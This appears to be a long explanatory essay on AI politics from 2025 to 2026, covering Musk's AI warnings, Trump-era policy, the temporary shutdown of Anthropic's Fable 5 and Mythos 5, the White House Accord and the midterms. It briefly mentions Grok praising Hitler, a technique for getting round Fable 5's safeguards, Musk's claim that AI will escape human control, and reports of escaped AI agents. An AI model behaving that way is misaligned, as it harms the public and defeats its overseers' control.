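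When Musk and the others endorsed Amodei's essay, David Sacks, an investor who had by then left Trump's government, was the first on the accelerationist side to respond. Berkowitz reports that Sacks and other influential people in Silicon Valley spent that Saturday arguing that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Late that night Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He did not include Musk in the challenge, though Musk had endorsed the essay before OpenAI's Sam Altman did.

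The industry's other opponents of the slowdown thought it unnecessary. Huamani reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said companies already face "significant liability" and can each set a safe pace. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, said market forces removed the need for new laws. Trump also rejected the slowdown. No reply from Verdon to Musk's post is documented.

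At least one writer has defended the slowdown on accelerationist grounds. Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Accelerationists ought to recognise the idea from the history of nuclear power, their favourite source of energy. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, public fear and new rules held the industry back for decades, and a slower start with fewer accidents might have produced more reactors.

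Verdon believes that pessimists help bring about what they expect, so he ought to be harder on Musk, who has described AI doom to a larger audience than almost anyone. Yet Verdon told Manifold that Musk was "winning the game". He seems to judge Musk by what he builds, but doomers by what they say.

### Why Musk warns and races at once

Musk warns about companies that build AI and now runs one, which people explain in different ways. He may sincerely fear AI but build it because he thinks others will anyway. He may be using the warnings to hold back competitors. Or he may believe his warnings, but not strongly enough to give up much because of them.

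There is a good case that Musk's fears about AI are sincere. He began his warnings nearly a decade before he had an AI company of his own to protect, and they have changed little since. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. The best single piece of evidence is his support for SB 1047, which his allies in the presidential campaign opposed. Hetzner notes that the bill would probably have affected Musk himself, since xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis.

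In August 2026 Musk gave a starker version to the staff of Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Citing a report in The Information, Landymore (2026) writes in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that Musk told them AI will inevitably escape human control, so SpaceX must build it before others do. Landymore finds this senseless, since it should not matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. But the builder may still influence what the AI becomes, as parents do with children they can no longer control. Musk has said that an AI built to seek the truth would find humanity too interesting to destroy, and if he believes that, it matters a great deal to him whose AI comes first.

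But xAI would then have to be good at shaping an AI's character, and its record is poor. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed an update that had led the chatbot to echo users' extremist posts. It launched its next model, Grok 4, the following night, apologised three days after that, and did not publish a safety report on the model until August. At the launch Musk said he had somewhat reconciled himself to AI turning out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. In the 2026 trial of his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission, Musk also had to answer questions about xAI's safety record.

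The suspicion that Musk wants to hold back competitors rests mainly on timing. xAI was incorporated in Nevada on 9 March 2023, according to state records, about two weeks before the pause letter, so Musk was preparing to develop AI when he signed a call for others to stop. A six-month halt on systems stronger than GPT-4 would not have held xAI back, since it had no model. By September 2026 he was again behind, and his company stood to gain if the leaders slowed down. Verdon had said in June that Musk "has to catch up on algorithms", and that November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), Musk reportedly named his engineers' chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete".

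The same article describes SpaceX renting data center capacity to rivals, including Anthropic and Google, so it would also lose revenue if they needed less. Self-interest of this kind cannot explain Musk's 2014 warnings either, or his support for a bill that bound xAI along with everyone else, though it may well have affected when he chose to speak up.

The most likely explanation is that Musk's fear is real but his commitment is weak. This would explain both his long record of warnings and his haste with Grok, without assuming a secret plan. Grech (2026) writes in *Dario Is Right* that Musk's three-word endorsement in September involved no sacrifice, and that neither he nor Altman defended the slowdown in the days after Trump attacked it. Musk did post that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time", Huamani reports, but that remark was about himself rather than the plan. Huamani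 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting outside evaluators, but does not say the same of SpaceX.

Actions that require sacrifice would be better evidence than posts, and Sacks's challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic is a fair test for Musk as well. The evidence so far suggests that SpaceX is developing AI much as before. On 17 September, five days after Musk's post, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX had discussed buying customer records from defunct startups to train Grok. On 21 September the company released Grok 4.7, its most capable model yet. Deutscher (2026) writes in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that it had a new base model, which is produced by the first and usually longest phase of training, and that SpaceX claimed record scores at refusing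 malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity.

The release does not prove that Musk ignored his own advice, because SpaceX must have done most of the training before Amodei's essay appeared, and Amodei had not asked anyone to stop. SpaceX is not publicly known to have delayed a training run since September, though it need not announce a delay. Even a delay would be hard to interpret while SpaceX is behind, since it might have run short of good ideas rather than chosen to wait. It would be better evidence that Musk follows his own advice if he gave Anthropic or OpenAI a week or two with the next Grok before its release, as he proposed in the Economist. SpaceX could do that without a law or a treaty, but Deutscher's account of the Grok 4.7 launch mentions no such review.

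## What Trump's government has done for accelerationists

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, directing officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's that might hold American AI back. The investors who had endorsed Trump for the sake of startups got their main request on AI almost at once. The revocation changed little in practice, because Biden's order had covered few models, if any. The investors had worried more about what that order might lead to, and their only assurance about that was Trump's word.

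### What the investors received

Accelerationists gained the most on crypto. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, an exchange that Andreessen Horowitz had backed from its early days, and in July Trump signed the first federal law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The Biden administration's proposal to tax unrealized gains lapsed when it left office. In July 2025 the White House also published an AI plan that favoured open models and quicker permits for data centres and power plants, which is close to e/acc's programme.

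Several people from the investors' circle took office. David Sacks became Trump's "czar" for AI and crypto. Sriram Krishnan left his partnership at Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor, the firm's first employee, took over the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service. None of the movement's founders is known to have joined the government.

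The circle's influence over AI policy seems to have shrunk since. Sacks stepped down as AI czar in 2026 but continued to co-lead the president's council of science and technology advisers. In October 2026 Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using his new name for AI. *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its three vice chairs are Kupor; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Clayton succeeds a venture capitalist, and as an intelligence chief he is likely to see AI mainly as a question of security.

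### Technology investors against populists

Krishnan's appointment set off the first open fight between the two wings of Trump's coalition. In December 2024 the activist Laura Loomer attacked him for having proposed to lift the limits on how many green cards go to people from any one country. Populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, want fewer immigrants and distrust large technology companies, while technology investors want foreign engineers. Musk, who once held an H-1B visa, promised to "go to war" for the H-1B programme. Trump sided with Musk and said he had always liked the visas.

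Nine months later Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. Google can pay that for an engineer it badly wants, but a company with ten employees usually cannot. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained about this kind of rule in 2024.

The same people disagreed about state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Investors supported the idea because a startup has trouble following fifty sets of rules. But Congress had no federal rules to replace the state laws, and Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* described people on the right growing nervous about what might go wrong. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

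Trump tried again that December with an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order gave the investors less than they had hoped to get from Congress.

The budget bill also temporarily ended Musk's friendship with Trump. Musk had spent the first months of 2025 running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and contracts. He left at the end of May and within days called the bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would add to the national debt. On 5 June the two men quarrelled in public. Musk said Trump would have lost the election without him, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Bannon, Musk's enemy since the visa dispute, wanted the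 government to seize SpaceX.

AI had no visible part in this break. If Musk had stopped the bill, he would also have stopped the ban on state AI laws, which was still in it. In July he announced a new political party, which came to nothing, and by November he was again a guest at a White House dinner. He returned without any known concession from Trump on AI.

### The charge of a "decel president"

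404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the investors' bargain failed, and it calls Trump a "decel", the movement's own insult. Techmeme's one-line summary of the article, *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, cites a brain drain and tariffs that hurt technology companies. Its headline counts Musk as an effective accelerationist, which he has never called himself, but the criticism of Trump applies either way.

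The tariffs are a mixed case. Within days of announcing them in April 2025, Trump exempted computers, smartphones and most chips. He later put 50 per cent duties on steel and many copper products, which are used in power stations, transmission lines and data centers. These duties make power plants more expensive, which is a setback for a movement that measures progress by energy use, even if the permits come through faster.

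The government also cancelled many research grants and proposed cutting more than half of the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science. Congress refused most of that cut. The cancelled grants and the visa fee still gave young scientists reasons to work elsewhere, though any brain drain would take years to measure.

Metcalf (2025), a researcher at the institute Data & Society, takes the opposite view of the same events in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*. He thinks the alliance between Trump and the technology industry is based on a shared strategy of accelerationism. On his reading, DOGE began replacing civil servants with AI systems so that whoever controls the systems would control what the government does. He thinks the best explanation for the cuts to biomedical research is a belief that AI will soon do most scientists'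 work.

Metcalf and 404 Media mean different things by "accelerationism". Metcalf defines it as speeding up forces "aimed at hastening the collapse of existing institutions", which also covers Nick Land and violent militias. Cutting research budgets is accelerationist by that definition, but the opposite by e/acc's standard, which is growth. Metcalf is persuasive about how much power comes with running the government's computers, but his explanation of the research cuts is a guess at motive. Hostility to universities or a wish to save money would explain the cuts at least as well.

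### The models that Washington switched off

Until 2026, accelerationists could say that the government had at least left AI models themselves alone. That changed after Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Early in June, Trump signed an executive order that let officials vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

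Anthropic released Mythos 5 to approved organizations and Fable 5, which was built on Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), on 12 June the government used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it had to switch both models off for everyone, three days after the launch, as Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

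The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the technique, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had done the work. Amazon also makes its own AI models, so the episode was an unhappy early example of the mutual inspection that Musk favours, and it ended with Fable leaving the market.

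Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He told reporters that if the government wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Sacks instead blamed Anthropic's Dario Amodei, saying he had come to Washington in April and described Mythos as a cyber weapon. Sacks acknowledged "some truth" in the warning.

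The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in exchange to watch for security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models.

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before anyone issued an order. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, only about 20 customers approved by the administration could use the model. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model generally on 9 July, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026). *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) called the model the first American frontier model to clear a government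 access process.

Both delays were short and the companies recovered, but the precedent matters more. Biden's order had asked developers only for reports. The government of Trump, whom Andreessen chose over Biden, took a finished model away from its users over a weekend without publishing its reasons. The same government had announced in May 2025 that it would scrap a Biden rule restricting exports of AI chips and of the most advanced models' weights.

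### Access or policy

Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, has criticized the investors over this contrast. In May 2026, as Trump's vetting plan was taking shape, Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) called it a worse version of Biden's. Three days after the shutdown, Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) that some of Trump's Silicon Valley backers were loudly defending it and that others were "conspicuously quiet". It is unclear what Andreessen, Horowitz or Verdon thought of the shutdown, though Verdon's opposition to AI regulation makes his approval unlikely.

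*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling the improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

Masnick's larger charge, in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), is that the investors never cared much about policy and wanted access to power. He relies mostly on the July 2024 podcast, in which Andreessen and Horowitz complained that Biden would not see them and described a three-hour dinner at Trump's golf club. Horowitz also mentioned that Ivanka Trump and her children had just been at his house. Andreessen said they had "confirmed" Trump's AI policy at the dinner, which Masnick finds laughable given Trump's long history of telling people what they want to hear.

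The podcast also contains evidence against Masnick's theory. Horowitz said they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary, so they had access to the White House but disliked what officials told them. They had also published a detailed agenda before the endorsement, and on crypto they got much of it. But Horowitz later promised money to Kamala Harris, which fits Masnick's theory rather well, because a donor who wants access has reason to give money to both sides. Wanting access and wanting good policy are hard to separate in people who think good policy comes from listening to them. Masnick's criticism of their judgement is stronger than his account of their motives, since they treated a dinner conversation as a guarantee.

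The investors could answer him with Horowitz's remark on the same podcast: "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A model that can find security holes in the world's software might need regulation. But that would justify a rule about dangerous models, not an unexplained order against one company, and Masnick suspects that the order had little to do with danger. In Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), published a day after his first article, he used Axios interviews with White House officials to attribute the order to a six-year-old grudge of Trump's. If he is right, the investors have a worse problem than regulation, because startups can't plan for a president's grudges.

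### Effective altruism as an official enemy

In September 2026 the government began to sound much more like e/acc. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* that Trump responded to the laboratories' call to slow down by declaring, "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and said that it pleased only China. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Pentagon, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Emil Michael called the altruists' ideology "dangerous" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused them of trying to "strong arm" the military into submission.

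Effective accelerationism began as a joke about effective altruism, and cabinet members were now attacking its favourite target, though for different reasons. Hegseth objected to Anthropic's attempt to limit, in a contract, what the military could do with its models. When the private company refused the government's terms, the government punished it by designating it a national security risk. Someone who believes in many competing centers of power, as Verdon does, ought to side with the company, whatever its employees think about the end of the world.

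Forlini says the government opposed regulation because officials feared losing ground to China and worried that a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) likewise attributes the position to the belief that American technological primacy is a matter of national security. Clayton expressed that belief when he took over the task force, saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

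A government acting on these motives will often do what accelerationists want, but the two differ when speed and security conflict. In June 2026 the government chose what it considered security, whereas an accelerationist would have left Fable 5 running. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" provided they did not leave the country far behind China. That remark follows naturally from what he told Andreessen and Horowitz over dinner in 2024, that AI was very scary and America had to win, but not from any e/acc tenet.

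Vice President JD Vance, whom e/acc supporters had cheered in 2024, was even further from accelerationism. He told AI companies not to ask the government for regulation, but also said that "if you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop". Sacks had made a similar point in his challenge to the laboratories. Both men opposed new rules without defending speed for its own sake. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, considers Vance's half-sceptical tone an act, and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

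### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after dismissing the call for a slowdown, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

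Aronoff (2026), in *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want*, saw a shared "sense of total impunity" in Trump and the technology executives. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) gives her some support, as it found venture capitalists and founders at an October conference in San Francisco "ebullient" about the government's hands-off approach.

An outside auditor is still more oversight than the accelerationists' allies had asked for. The Accord was convenient for Musk, who had endorsed a slowdown that Trump rejected, because it let him sign a safety agreement in Trump's presence without slowing anything. It also gave SpaceX a date by which outsiders should be checking its work. Whether SpaceX hires a demanding auditor will be better evidence of Musk's intentions than his signature.

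### Polls, money and the midterms

Most Americans disagreed with Trump about the danger of AI. In a Politico poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Equal shares of Trump's and Harris's voters, 17 per cent, thought this almost certain. In another survey, 60 per cent rejected the government's main argument, saying they wanted the country to slow AI down to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began attacking effective altruism. The attacks may not have caused this, since news of escaped AI agents was frightening people in the same weeks.

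Answers like these can overstate how much voters care. Voters ranked AI only 22nd among the most important issues, about level with crime. Some Republicans in close races changed their position anyway. Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". In Colorado, a political committee backed by Trump's money attacked a Democrat for supporting data centers.

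The accelerationists' allies had prepared for the election by funding Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. It began with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the PAC was in trouble by mid-October 2026. It had reported no new donations for a quarter. Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving, and Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Hashim and Irwin's own newsletter had helped provoke those protests.

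The group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had a little over $20 million left. Its largest known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. The PAC spent $8.2 million against him in a congressional primary, and he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The PAC also gave $200,000 to support a congressman who had co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Opposing groups were raising money quickly. One of them, backed by Anthropic, gave another $3 million to help elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to Congress.

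In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and Irwin write for, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well.

Accelerationists suffered their clearest defeat over data centers. Voters sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The movement wants humanity to use far more energy and needs places to build data centers, but federal permits are of limited help where local residents can vote. Transformer wrote that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign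 it.
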